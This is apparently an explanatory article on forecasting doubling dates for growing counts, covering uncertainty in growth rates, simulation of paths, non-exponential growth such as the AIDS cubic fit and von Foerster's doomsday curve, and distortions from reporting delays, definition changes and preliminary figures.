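| Error in r and independent future shocks | 3.1 years (February 2029) | 7.3 years (April 2033) |
| The same, with shocks that carry over | 2.8 years (October 2028) | 8.6 years (August 2034) |

The last row uses a correction that Farmer and Lafond found they needed when they tested the formula on past data.

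### Testing the formula on past technologies

They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, all of which had become significantly cheaper over time. For each past year, they estimated r and K from the five latest changes up to that year, forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This method, called hindcasting, produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by its estimated K so that they could pool steady technologies with volatile ones.

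The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon in proportion to h + h²/m, as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. The best-fitting explanation was that shocks carry over, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, running from 0 for no carry-over to 1, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons. The corrected errors also followed the bell-shaped distribution that the theory predicts. Because they chose 0.63 to match the errors, this agreement is less impressive than a true forecast would be. Averaging the values estimated separately for each technology gave only 0.25, which was inconsistent with the data.

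Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also showed signs of bias, with progress slower than forecast. Using more years of past data steadily reduced the errors, up to 16 years, the longest window tested in detail. This suggests that the growth rates of these technologies changed little, which favours long fitting windows here, unlike for the epidemics and AI time horizons in the previous section.

The number of items in a catalogue may behave differently from costs. Farmer and Lafond say that the amount produced seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend.

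There is a further problem with applying the formula to a running total. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 products and showed why cumulative production looks so steady. If yearly production is a random walk whose growth rate is g and whose yearly changes have standard deviation σ, then

K² of the cumulative total ≈ σ² tanh(g/2)

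where tanh(g/2) is close to g/2 for slow growth. In their data, yearly changes in the output of primary aluminium had a standard deviation of 0.256, and those in its cumulative output only 0.040. At g = 0.15, additions with σ = 0.18 produce a total with K = 0.05, the value in the example above.

This K is too small for long forecasts, because the formula assumes that each year's change is independent of the last. If additions jump and stay high, the total grows faster for years. For the catalogue in the example, future shocks alone give ln N a standard deviation of about 0.15 after five years, while K√h gives 0.11. The gap widens further ahead. The carry-over correction happens to close most of the gap at five years, but it is safer to model the additions and sum them.

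### Why yearly bounds don't add up

Suppose a forecaster expects a catalogue with 300,000 records to gain 60,000 a year, with a 90% interval of 48,000 to 72,000 for each year. The expected gains can be added, giving 300,000 new records in five years and a doubling date of 1 January 2031. Adding the yearly bounds, which gives 240,000 to 360,000, does not generally produce a 90% interval for the five-year total.

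If the errors in different years are independent, 360,000 is far too high for a 95th percentile. It would take an unusually good year five times running, and the chance of a total that high is about one in 8,500. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the margin grows with the square root of the number of years, and the correct range is about 273,000 to 327,000. The effect on the date is large:

| How yearly errors relate | Early bound | Late bound |
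|---|---|---|
| Independent from year to year | July 2030 | June 2031 |
| The same error every year | March 2030 | April 2032 |

Adding the yearly bounds is correct only in the second row, where the same error in the level of additions recurs every year. Both rows have the same yearly intervals, so the forecaster can't tell from the intervals which row applies. Perez-Diaz and colleagues state that, in general, a quantile of a sum is not the sum of the quantiles, and the distribution of the sum depends on how the errors depend on one another. They also found that two-thirds of the recent general-purpose forecasting models they surveyed produce only single values or separate distributions for each date, so a forecaster using one of those models has to get the dependence between years from another source.

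### Simulating the paths

The standard solution is to simulate many complete future paths. *Prediction intervals for aggregates*, a chapter of an OTexts forecasting textbook, simulates 10,000 possible paths for the next six months of Australian gas production and adds up each one. The same method can be applied to a doubling date.

1. Fit a model to the additions, including how much they vary and how far one period's level carries over to the next.
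2. For each simulated path, draw a growth rate from the range that the data allow. Using the same best estimate for every path would leave out the error in r.
3. Draw the additions one period at a time, starting each period from the level that the path has reached.
4. Add them to the stock on the base date, and record the first date on which the total is at least 2N0.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the dates. The 500th is the early bound of a 90% interval and the 9,500th is the late bound.

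A hypothetical catalogue has 300,000 records on 1 January 2026, 40,000 of them added during 2025. Each year the additions either stay level or rise by 30%, with equal chances, so they grow by 15% a year on average. This gives 16 equally likely paths over four years and 256 over eight, few enough to work out every one without a computer.

| By the end of | Paths that have doubled | Chance |
|---|---|---|
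| 2029 | 1 of 16 | 6% |
| 2030 | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| 2031 | 57 of 64 | 89% |
| 2032 | 126 of 128 | 98% |
| 2033 | 256 of 256 | 100% |

The doubling will most likely come in 2030 or 2031, with a smaller chance that it comes as late as 2033. Step 2 would widen this range, since the example treats the chances of growth as known.

Dropping paths that haven't doubled when the simulation ends makes the upper bound too early. If the forecaster stopped at the end of 2031, seven of the 64 paths, or 11%, would still be short of the target, so the 95th percentile of the date would be "after 2031". Without those seven paths, it would fall in 2031, about a year too early. De la Peña (2011), in *On a new approach for estimating threshold crossing times*, deals with the same problem in climate projections, where some model runs never cross a given threshold. He also compared crossing dates from individual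 runs with the more common practice of averaging all the runs and finding when the average crosses. Using the individual runs did better in several situations, and it also gives a distribution of dates instead of a single date.

### What counts as doubled

These methods give a usable date only if the question has an exact target. The base date sets both the starting total and the number to reach, and at steady growth, moving it by six months moves the doubling date by six months. If a forecaster writes "double today's total" and publishes the forecast three months later, readers could take "today" to mean either the writing date or the publication date, which give different targets.

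The total also needs a definition. A catalogue may contain duplicates, withdrawn entries and reserved numbers that have no entry yet, and a count that includes them can grow at a different rate from one that doesn't. If curators can delete entries, the total can cross the target and then fall back below it, so the question should specify whether the first crossing counts.

The doubling target depends on which snapshot supplies the base count. Catalogues add old records late, so the total for 1 January 2026 as it stood that day may differ from the total for the same date looked up two years later. If the target is fixed from the original snapshot and curators later add 3% more records dated before the base date, those records count toward the target. At 15% growth, they bring the doubling date forward by about ten weeks. A precise question specifies the snapshot, as in "On what date will the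 catalogue's daily file first contain at least 200,000 published records, twice the 100,000 in the file of 1 January 2026?"

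## When growth is faster or slower than exponential

The doubling time is ln 2 / r only when growth is exponential. When it isn't, a doubling date calculated from this formula can be far off, even if the target is exact and the bounds are carefully calculated. Under other laws of growth, the doubling time changes as the total grows, and each law has its own formula.

Most of these formulas come from one integral. Suppose the rate of additions depends only on the current total, so that dN/dt = F(N) for some function F. A small increase dN takes a time dN/F(N), and summing those times from N to 2N gives the doubling time:

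T = integral from N to 2N of ds/F(s)

For exponential growth, F(s) = rs and the integral is (ln(2N) − ln N)/r, which is again ln 2 / r. *The doubling time analysis for modified infectious disease Richards model* (Smirnova, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2022) uses the same integral to find doubling times for several epidemic curves that aren't exponential.

### Powers of time

Some totals grow as a power of time, N = c t^m. Setting c(t + T)^m equal to 2c t^m and taking the mth root of both sides gives

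T = t(2^(1/m) − 1)

For a given m, the doubling time is a fixed fraction of the total's age. When m is 1, additions are constant and the doubling time equals the total's age, as with the catalogue that started empty. When m is 3, the fraction is 0.26, so a ten-year-old total doubles in 2.6 years and a twenty-year-old total doubles in 5.2. The constant c drops out, so the doubling time doesn't depend on the size of the total.

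Epidemiologists often use the generalized-growth model instead, dN/dt = rN^p, where p is between 0 and 1. Exponential growth is the case p = 1 and constant additions are the case p = 0. With F(s) = rs^p, the integral is

T = N^(1−p) (2^(1−p) − 1) / (r(1 − p))

When p is below 1, T rises with N, and every doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Solving the equation for N shows how the model relates to a power of time:

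N(t) = [r(1 − p)t + N0^(1−p)]^(1/(1−p))

Apart from a shift in the starting date, this is a power of time with m = 1/(1 − p).

| p | Matching power of time (m) | Extra time for each successive doubling | Doubling time after ten doublings, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (exponential) | 0% | 1 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 2.8% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.2% | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 26% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 41% | 32 |
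| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1,024 |

A forecaster who knows the total's current growth rate, I/N, can replace r in the formula and get

T = (N/I) (2^(1−p) − 1) / (1 − p)

The invented catalogue with 100,000 records is growing at 0.113 a year. Its next doubling takes 6.1 years if p is 1 (exponential growth), 6.3 years if p is 0.9 and 6.9 years if p is 2/3 (cubic growth). The next doubling date is therefore less than a year later under cubic growth than under exponential growth. But three doublings take more than 26 years under cubic growth, compared with 18 under exponential growth.

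### Curves with a ceiling

A power of time slows down but never stops. The logistic and Richards curves, which Ma and colleagues recommended for epidemics, level off at a final total K. For the Richards curve the integral gives

T = ln 2 / r + (1/(ar)) ln{[1 − (N/K)^a] / [1 − (2N/K)^a]}

where a sets how abruptly growth slows, and the logistic curve is the case a = 1. The first term is the exponential doubling time. The second is close to zero while the total is tiny and goes to infinity as N approaches K/2, because a total that has passed half its ceiling can't double. The table gives the doubling time as a multiple of ln 2 / r.

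| Total as a share of K | Richards, a = 0.5 | Logistic, a = 1 | Richards, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.14 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.61 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 25% | 2.54 | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| 40% | 4.60 | 2.58 | 1.61 |
| 45% | 6.36 | 3.46 | 2.03 |
| 50% | never doubles | never doubles | never doubles |

Estimating the shape of such a curve is difficult. Smirnova and colleagues simulated an outbreak with K = 600, p = 1 and a = 0.15, added noise, and fitted a version of the Richards curve that also includes p. Their estimate of K was close, at 620 (95% interval 560 to 650). The intervals for p (0.77 to 1.3) and a (0.13 to 0.96) were much less precise, so the fit was consistent with both an early, gradual slowdown and a much more abrupt one.

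### Nearly exponential epidemics

Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, tested what happens when a forecaster assumes exponential growth but actual growth is slightly slower. They simulated 500 outbreaks from the generalized-growth model, starting from one case, with r at 0.4 a day and random variation in the case counts. They tried values of p between 0.9 and 0.96. A disease generation, the time from one infection to those it causes, lasted five days.

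Chowell and Viboud then fitted both an exponential and the generalized-growth model to daily new cases over the first three, four or five generations. The exponential model's estimates of r were biased, and both the bias and the fit to the data got worse with longer fitting periods and lower values of p. The generalized-growth model's estimates centred on the true r and became more precise with more data. Finally, they fitted both models to three generations and forecast the next three. Even at p = 0.96, the exponential forecasts diverged from the true outbreaks within a few generations.

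The curves without random variation show roughly how large these errors are. At p = 0.96 the outbreak has 216 cases on day 15 and about 18,100 on day 30. An exponential that also starts from one case and reaches 216 on day 15 will multiply by 216 again by day 30, giving about 46,900 cases, 2.6 times too many. At p = 0.9 the outbreak has 110 cases on day 15, and the matching exponential is 4.6 times too high on day 30.

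The early data contain few signs of this. At p = 0.96, the two curves differ by about two cases halfway through the first 15 days (17 against 15), while chance alone moves a count of 17 by four or more. After five generations, the halfway counts are 95 and 67, a difference that is much easier to see. Chowell and Viboud warn that a short early record may not be enough to tell exponential growth from slower growth, and that the forecast should then have wide bounds. A model that allows only exponential growth gives narrow bounds.

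Real epidemics vary more than the simulated ones. Chowell and Viboud list estimates of p above 0.85 for plague in Bombay in 1905 and influenza in San Francisco in 1918, about 0.5 for HIV/AIDS in Japan, and 0.4 for foot-and-mouth disease on farms in Uruguay. The average for Ebola in West African districts was about 0.6. A few districts were close to 1, while Bomi in Liberia and Kenema in Sierra Leone were near 0.1, meaning new cases appeared at an almost constant rate.

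### AIDS in the United States

The early AIDS epidemic in the United States slowed in this way. Wiley, Echenberg and colleagues (1986), in *Modeling the incidence of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, reported that cumulative cases in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles had doubled in the 10 to 11 months before July 1984. They warned that cases might not keep increasing at that rate.

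At the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Colgate, Stanley and colleagues (1989) examined the national totals kept by the Centers for Disease Control, or CDC, the federal public health agency. They found that the total had grown as the cube of time. Their best fit was

A = 174.6 (t − 1981.2)³ + 340

where A is the cumulative number of cases and t is the date in years. It matched the data from mid-1982 to early 1987 to within 2%. On this curve, the next doubling takes 7 months from the start of 1983, 9 months from the start of 1984, and then 12, 15 and 18 months from the start of each following year. Colgate and colleagues put the whole change at a rise from less than half a year to more than two years.

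Plotting the cube root of the total against time turns cubic growth into a straight line, so the fit can be checked by eye. The national plot was nearly straight, as were separate plots by race, sex and sexual preference, and all of them gave about the same start time when extended back to zero.

Colgate and colleagues rejected the common explanation that safer behaviour had caused the slowdown. AIDS appears years after infection with HIV, so people who fell ill in the early and mid-1980s had mostly caught the virus before anyone knew about it. The epidemic had not run out of people to infect either, since even the first few thousand cases followed the cubic curve. They also considered whether the long and variable delay between infection and AIDS could make exponential growth in infections look cubic in the case counts, and concluded that the counts would look exponential again after an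 initial period.

Their own explanation was that people mix mostly with others of similar risk, so HIV spreads through the highest-risk groups first and then through lower-risk ones. They assumed that the number of people at risk level x falls off as 1/x³, which roughly matched surveys of sexual behaviour. A rough calculation then gives cubic growth. Infection spreads through a group at a speed proportional to x, so it fills the group in a time proportional to 1/x. After t years it has filled every group above a level proportional to 1/t. The number of people above level x is proportional to 1/x², so the number with HIV grows as t². If they develop AIDS at a steady rate, annual cases also grow as t² and the cumulative total grows as t³. In *Risk behavior-based model of the cubic growth of acquired immunodeficiency syndrome*, the team concluded that, if this is right, the slowdown came from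 this pattern of spread and not from changes in behaviour.

The best-known forecast came in 1986, when the US Public Health Service projected 270,000 cumulative AIDS cases by the end of 1991. According to *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, the CDC's count through 1991 was 230,941, so the projection was 17% too high. Five other approaches of the time, using quadratic, cubic and logistic formulas, gave between 185,000 and 324,000.

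| Forecast of cumulative cases through 1991 | Cases | Compared with 230,941 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time from the start of 1986 | about 780,000 | 3.4 times as many |
| Public Health Service, 1986 | 270,000 | 17% too high |
| Cubic curve fitted to data up to early 1987 | 220,000 | 5% too low |

The first row takes the cubic curve's total at the start of 1986 and continues its growth rate at that time, a doubling every 1.1 years, for six years. Slowing growth had such a large effect because six years is more than five doublings at that rate.

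The cubic curve's success is partly luck. In 1987 the CDC widened its definition of AIDS, and by late 1988 about 14% of all recorded cases fell under the new categories. Without those categories, the 1991 count would have been lower, closer to the cubic curve or below it, and further below the official projection.

New infections had also started to fall before the decline could show in the case count. Bosh, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated Annual Number of HIV Infections*, estimate that annual infections rose from 20,000 in 1981 to a peak of 130,400 in 1984 and 1985, and were 50,000 to 58,000 between 1991 and 2007. Extrapolating from AIDS cases in 1986 could not detect that fall, because most of the people recently infected were not yet ill.

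Two epidemiologists, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, made the opposite mistake in 1990 when they applied Farr's law, a rule from 1840 that epidemics rise and fall symmetrically, like a bell curve. They fitted a bell curve to the annual cases from 1982 to 1987, and the fit was close. The curve peaked in late 1988 and implied about 200,000 cases in all, with the epidemic at a low point by the mid-1990s.

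On a bell curve, the growth rate of the additions falls by the same amount each year. In Bregman and Langmuir's projection it fell by about 0.145 a year, which took annual cases from 21,978 in 1988 to 18,363 in 1990 and 921 in 1995. They projected the whole decline from six years of data, all from the rising side of the curve. At about the same time, the CDC projected 52,000 to 57,000 diagnoses for 1990 alone, after allowing for the slowing trend. The cumulative count passed Bregman and Langmuir's projected final total before the end of 1991, and Bosh and colleagues' estimates show that HIV kept spreading at a steady rate for many years afterwards.

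### World population and Friday 13 November 2026

If p is above 1 in the generalized-growth model, growth is faster than exponential and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling time is

T = N^(1−p) (1 − 2^(1−p)) / (r(p − 1))

At p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 100 years, the next three take 50, 25 and 12.5, and the total approaches 200 years as the doublings continue. The curve therefore reaches infinity 200 years after the start. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

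In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, found that world population had grown like this for two thousand years. Their explanation was that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the hazards that limit its growth. They fitted a curve by least squares to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

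"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science*, fitted a curve to estimates of world population. The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average. Its doubling time is about half the number of years left before 2026.87, which falls on 13 November 2026.

The population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also said the fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed the date and expected society to regulate its own numbers. Von Foerster's article does end by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold population at a chosen level by controlling birth rates.

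For more than thirty years, though, the curve looked as if it might be too low. Umpleby's 1987 check in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. WATTBA's *Doomsday* (2026), a Dutch news article, puts the start of the visible shortfall at about 1993, so the two accounts differ by about a year. The article gives the current population as just over 8 billion, while the formula gives more than 200 billion for the start of 2026.

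The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at just over 2% a year around 1963. The total stayed above the curve for another three decades because it was already above it, and because a large young generation was still having children. The doubling times show the change more clearly. Population took 47 years to go from 2 billion in 1927 to 4 billion in 1974. The formula implied that the next doubling would take about 27 years, but it took 48.

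The margin of 5.5 years covered errors in fitting the formula and assumed that the formula would keep holding. Von Foerster and his colleagues were confident partly because earlier fits would have worked too. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the population estimates available to him. On a two-thousand-year scale, they needed to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. But under hyperbolic growth, those last few decades contain infinitely many doublings.

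### Finite pools

The simplest limit on doubling is a fixed number of things to count, as with open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of these problems within a few months in 2026. Suppose a list has 100 well-known problems, and 32 of them were solved in the past six months. The count can double once, to 64, but a second doubling would require 128 solved problems, more than the list contains.

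Even the first doubling may take longer than six months. Suppose that every unsolved problem on the list has the same chance of falling in any given month. If 32 fall in six months, the number still open shrinks by a factor of 0.68 every six months. Going from 68 open problems to 36 then takes

6 × ln(36/68) / ln(0.68) = 9.9 months

Better AI systems could shorten this, and the remaining problems could be harder and lengthen it. Neither would make the list any longer.

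Mathematicians pose new problems, so a count of all solved problems has no such fixed ceiling. But a pool can run low if people use it faster than they refill it. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that good open problems are being "mined in a non-renewable fashion" and may become scarce. A forecaster needs at least a rough estimate of K for any catalogue of a limited population, since the total can double again only if it is below K/2.

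### Testing for a bend

The most direct test is whether the growth rate changes over time. The forecaster can calculate the monthly changes in ln N, or fit the logarithm of the additions with a term for the square of time. A significantly negative coefficient on that term means that the growth rate is falling. The additions are the better series for a catalogue that started from zero, because the logarithm of its running total curves even when the additions grow exponentially.

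Another method is to find the scale on which the data form a straight line. Exponential growth is straight when the vertical axis is logarithmic, cubic growth when it shows the cube root of N, and hyperbolic growth with p = 2 when it shows 1/N. The line on the 1/N plot reaches zero on the date when N would become infinite. Growth that follows a power of time gives a straight line when log N is plotted against log t, but only if t is counted from the right starting date, which the forecaster usually has to estimate.

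*Mathematical and Statistical Analysis of Doubling Times to Investigate the Early Spread* (2021) gives a test that uses the doubling times themselves. Under generalized growth, the jth doubling time satisfies

ln Tj = constant + j(1 − p) ln 2

so regressing the logarithms of successive doubling times on their order gives an estimate of p. In tests on 500 simulated outbreaks of 35 days, the first few doublings were enough for a reliable estimate.

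The regression has a slope of 0.26 for the eight doubling times that Muniz-Rodriguez and colleagues found outside Hubei in early 2020, which ran from 0.59 to 4.53 days. Each doubling took about 30% longer than the one before. The estimate of p is about 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.72, which rules out exponential growth. The fitted line would still have given a bad forecast. It puts the ninth doubling time at 4.6 days, but the ninth doubling needed 13,312 cases and the count levelled off at about 13,000.

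Slow-growing catalogues are much harder to test. Suppose again that monthly changes in ln N vary independently with a standard deviation σ of 0.003, and that their average is drifting down steadily. A regression of the changes on time over w months estimates the monthly drift with a standard error of

σ √(12/w³)

A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a drift 2.8 times its standard error. The last column below shows how long the total would take to double if it is now growing at 0.12 a year and a drift of that size continues. Without drift, it would take 5.8 years.

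| Length of record | Smallest drift with an 80% chance of detection (fall in r per year) | Time to double with that drift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.036 | never |
| 5 years | 0.009 | 8.5 years |
| 10 years | 0.003 | 6.3 years |

With two years of data, the test would miss a drift of 0.02 a year about two times out of three. If that drift continued, the catalogue would stop growing after six years with only 43% more records than it has now. So a straight line on a two-year chart is compatible with either doubling in 5.8 years or never doubling. Shocks that carry over from month to month would weaken the test further.

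A bend is easier to detect in a series that spans many doublings. The eight doublings outside Hubei took two weeks, while a catalogue growing at 12% a year goes through only 1.6 doublings in a decade. If its p were 0.9, its doubling time would lengthen by about 12% in that decade, and the test would detect the change about one time in five. This hardly matters for the next doubling, whose date moves by less than three months, but the date of the third moves by about two years.

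## Delays, revisions and changes in what is recorded

A forecaster who finds a bend in a running total still has to work out what caused it. The total counts records, and records can grow because more things happen or because people record a larger share of them. Write N for the actual total of events, p for the share of them that has reached the records, and O for the recorded total. Then O = pN, and

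ln O = ln N + ln p

If p is constant, it moves the line up or down without changing its slope. If p goes from p1 to p2 over t years, the two-point estimate of the growth rate is

r + ln(p2/p1)/t

where r is the growth rate of the events themselves. Suppose that events grow by 12% a year and that a catalogue captured 50% of them at the start of 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026. The catalogue's growth rate over those two years is 0.113 + 0.091 = 0.204, so its doubling time appears to be 3.4 years, while the events double every 6.1.

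The rate of 0.204 may be wrong even for predicting when the catalogue itself will double, because p can't go above 100%. From 60%, better recording can multiply the total by at most 1.67, which is less than one doubling.

### Reporting delays

Events take time to reach a catalogue. If the delay is always D, the recorded total at time t is the actual total at time t − D. Under exponential growth, that is

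N(t − D) = N(t) e^(−rD)

Delays vary from one event to the next, so the visible share is an average over all of them:

O(t) = N(t) E(e^(−rD))

Here E stands for the average, which doesn't depend on t. The records therefore grow at the same rate as the events as long as the pattern of delays stays the same.

Britton and Scalia Tomba give an example based on Ebola, in which cases double every 20 days (r = 0.0347) and deaths follow notification after nine days on average. If the delays are exponentially distributed, the visible share is 1/(1 + 0.0347 × 9), or 0.76, so about 24% of the eventual deaths among known cases have not yet occurred. The death count is 7.8 days behind what it would be without the delay, but it has the same doubling time. In their simulated outbreaks, the ratio of reported cases to infections averaged 0.70 when 4,500 cases had been reported, almost exactly the value the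 formula gives, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.68 and 0.72.

The share of events that have been recorded is constant only under exponential growth. Britton and Scalia Tomba show that it tends towards 1 if events arrive at a constant rate or their number grows as a power of time. When exponential growth slows, the share therefore rises as the backlog is recorded, and for a while the recorded total grows faster than the actual one.

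A change in the delay also affects the slope. If the average delay in the Ebola example fell from nine days to four and a half, the visible share would rise from 0.76 to 0.87. If that happened over 20 days, the doubling time over those days would appear to be 16.9 days instead of 20. In *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) simulated epidemics with several kinds of change in testing and reporting, and thought that a change in the delay might be the hardest to detect. The share of tests that come back positive, a common warning sign, stays roughly constant. To detect the change, analysts need the dates of symptoms, test and report for individual patients.

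### Counting by event date

So far, each record has counted from the day it entered the catalogue. Many series instead arrange records by the date of the event, which makes the latest periods incomplete. Suppose that events grow by 3% a month, and that a catalogue receives 40% of them by the end of the month in which they happen, 70% by the end of the next month, 90% a month later and all of them after that. At the end of December 2025 it would show these figures:

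| Month of event | Events | Share in the catalogue | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| August | 1,030 | 100% | 1,030 |
| September | 1,061 | 100% | 1,061 |
| October | 1,093 | 90% | 984 |
| November | 1,126 | 70% | 788 |
| December | 1,159 | 40% | 464 |

Events rose every month, but the records seem to peak in September and then fall by more than half. This apparent fall is harder to see in the running total. If monthly events have always grown by 3% a month, their total doubles every 23 months, but the event-dated total grew by 6.1% from the end of September to the end of December, which implies a doubling time of 35 months. A forecaster who didn't know about the delay would conclude that growth was slowing. A month later, the figures for October to December will have risen, and the apparent decline will start in November.

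If the forecaster counts the same records by date of entry, the total grows by 3% every month and the bend disappears.

The simplest remedy is to leave out every period whose count is still incomplete, which here means fitting only up to September. Pitzer and colleagues did something similar with US data they downloaded on 18 April 2020, treating 5 April as the last day with reliable estimates. But the fit would then miss any real slowdown in the last three months.

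The alternative is to divide each recent figure by the share of records that has normally arrived by then. Dividing December's 464 records by 0.40 gives 1,160, which is correct apart from rounding. Epidemiologists call such estimates nowcasts, and Pitzer and colleagues suggest them for inferring daily infections from delayed reports. The correction depends on the assumed share being accurate. If the curators worked faster than usual and entered 50% of December's events by the end of the month, dividing by 0.40 would give about 1,450, falsely implying a 29% rise over November.

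Estimating the shares from the delays of the latest entries makes delays look too short. In a growing series, recent events outnumber old ones, so short delays are over-represented among the entries that arrive on any given day. In the nine-day example, the deaths that occur on one day have an average delay of only 6.9 days. Britton and Scalia Tomba found the same bias in the time between one infection and the next, where a true average of 15 days looks like 12.6 when investigators trace backwards from new cases. It is safer to use events from long enough ago that nearly all of them have been recorded.

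Neither remedy works well when a catalogue has no regular delay. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI systems, opened in November 2020 and includes a false alarm from a Soviet nuclear warning system in 1983. Events enter such a database when someone submits them, which may be decades later. If volunteers add 500 old incidents in a year that also brings 500 new ones, the count by date of entry rises by 1,000, twice the number of new incidents. Counting by date of event removes that surge, but the counts for recent years stay incomplete for an unknown time.

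### Changes in effort

Many events never reach the records. Brinks, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Epidemiological measures for assessing the dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2-outbreak*. They simulated a 60-day Covid-19 outbreak, with a lockdown starting on day 25, under four patterns of case detection, and compared the results with the true values on days 15, 30, 45 and 60. A negative error in the doubling time means the estimate was too short.

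| Share of cases detected | Error in the cumulative count | Error in the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | −90% on all four days | 0% on all four days |
| 50% throughout | −50% on all four days | 0% on all four days |
| Rising, then falling | −54%, −33%, −29%, −29% | −20%, −13%, −12%, +1% |
| Falling, then rising | −18%, −27%, −27%, −27% | +4%, +6%, −3%, −17% |

A count that always misses nine cases in ten still gives the correct doubling time. The count in the last outbreak was much more complete, but by day 60 the doubling time estimated from it was 17% too short because detection had been improving. For informing the public, Brinks and colleagues recommend the doubling time over the cumulative count, and the effective reproduction number (the average number of people each case is currently infecting) over both. They left out sudden changes in detection, which they say can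 make any of these measures very unreliable.

Pitzer and colleagues simulated changes in the share of cases detected. A jump or drop on a single day temporarily changed the slope of the logarithm of the cumulative count and made estimates of the reproduction number wrong by a factor of up to two. A steady rise in the share made the estimated growth rate too high throughout, and a steady fall made it too low.

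Pitzer and colleagues suggest checking the number of tests and the percentage that come back positive. This percentage can also change when laboratories test more people without finding a larger share of the cases, and the estimated growth rate is then still sound. In the United States, the percentage fell from 20–25% in early March 2020 to about 15% in the middle of the month, which they put down to extra testing capacity. When the cause is unclear, they recommend estimating growth rates for both the number of people tested and the number of cases, and treating the two rates as rough bounds. For a catalogue, a similar check is to compare its growth with the number of submissions that curators reviewed or the number of organisations that can add entries. The number of such organisations has changed for software flaws.

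The more infections a count misses, the more it can grow through extra testing alone. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimates that 6.45 million Americans had caught the virus by 18 April 2020, against 721,245 confirmed cases. More testing could therefore have doubled the confirmed count three times without any new infections. The true number was probably between 3 and 20 times the confirmed count, which would allow from one and a half to more than four doublings.

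### Changes in definition

A change in the case definition can abruptly change a cumulative count. On 12 February 2020, Hubei began to include clinically diagnosed cases, which doctors had identified from symptoms and chest scans without a positive laboratory test. The province's health commission reported 14,840 new cases for that day, of which 13,332 were clinically diagnosed, and the cumulative total rose from 33,366 to 48,206. Taken at face value, this one-day rise of 44% implies a doubling time of 1.9 days. Without the clinically diagnosed cases, the total rose by 1,508, or 4.5%, which implies a doubling time of about 16 days.

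The data in *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* end three days before the jump. According to the paper, a longer doubling time indicates slower transmission only if the reporting rate stays the same. The series outside Hubei has no jump because the new category applied only to that province.

A one-off jump biases a log-linear regression most when it falls in the middle of the fitting window. If it raises ln N by b halfway through a window of length W, the slope rises by 1.5b/W, compared with b/W for the two-point formula. For example, if a catalogue growing at 12% a year imports another database halfway through a five-year window and becomes 10% larger, the regression slope rises from 0.113 to 0.142 per year, and the estimated doubling time falls from 6.1 years to 4.9.

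If the record-keepers publish the old and new categories separately, as Hubei did, the forecaster can subtract the new one. Otherwise, the regression can include a step:

ln N = a + rt + bS

where S is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The step absorbs the jump and leaves r to describe the growth on either side. This works for a single import. A wider definition usually raises later additions too, as happened with AIDS in the United States after 1987, and then it is better to use only data from after the change or a series that keeps the old definition throughout.

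### Preliminary and final figures

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires US companies to notify the government before completing large mergers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) posts a preliminary count of these transactions each month and publishes final counts in an annual report. *July HSR reported transactions climb to 233 as fiscal 2026 passes 2,000* (Robinson, 2026) gives two growth rates for the first ten months of fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

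| Figure for the same ten months of fiscal 2025 | Transactions | Growth to 2,091 in fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | 1,699 | 23.1% |
| Final | 1,614 | 29.6% |

The final figure of 1,614 for October to July is correct, since it matches the sum of the monthly counts in the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The preliminary figure comes from Robinson's record of the monthly postings.

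The 23.1% figure is the better estimate of growth because it compares two preliminary counts. The 29.6% figure compares a count that the agencies have already revised down by 5% with the preliminary 2026 count. If they revise the 2026 count down by the same proportion, growth between the final counts will also be 23.1%.

The full-year counts have the same problem. Fiscal 2026 closed with 2,555 transactions, which is 27.4% above the final count for 2025 and 21.6% above the preliminary one. If growth is exponential, these increases give doubling times of 2.9 and 3.5 years for the annual number of transactions. The 2026 count was still preliminary in December, according to *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026). Neither doubling time is much use for a forecast, since the annual count fell from 3,520 in 2021 to 1,805 in 2023.

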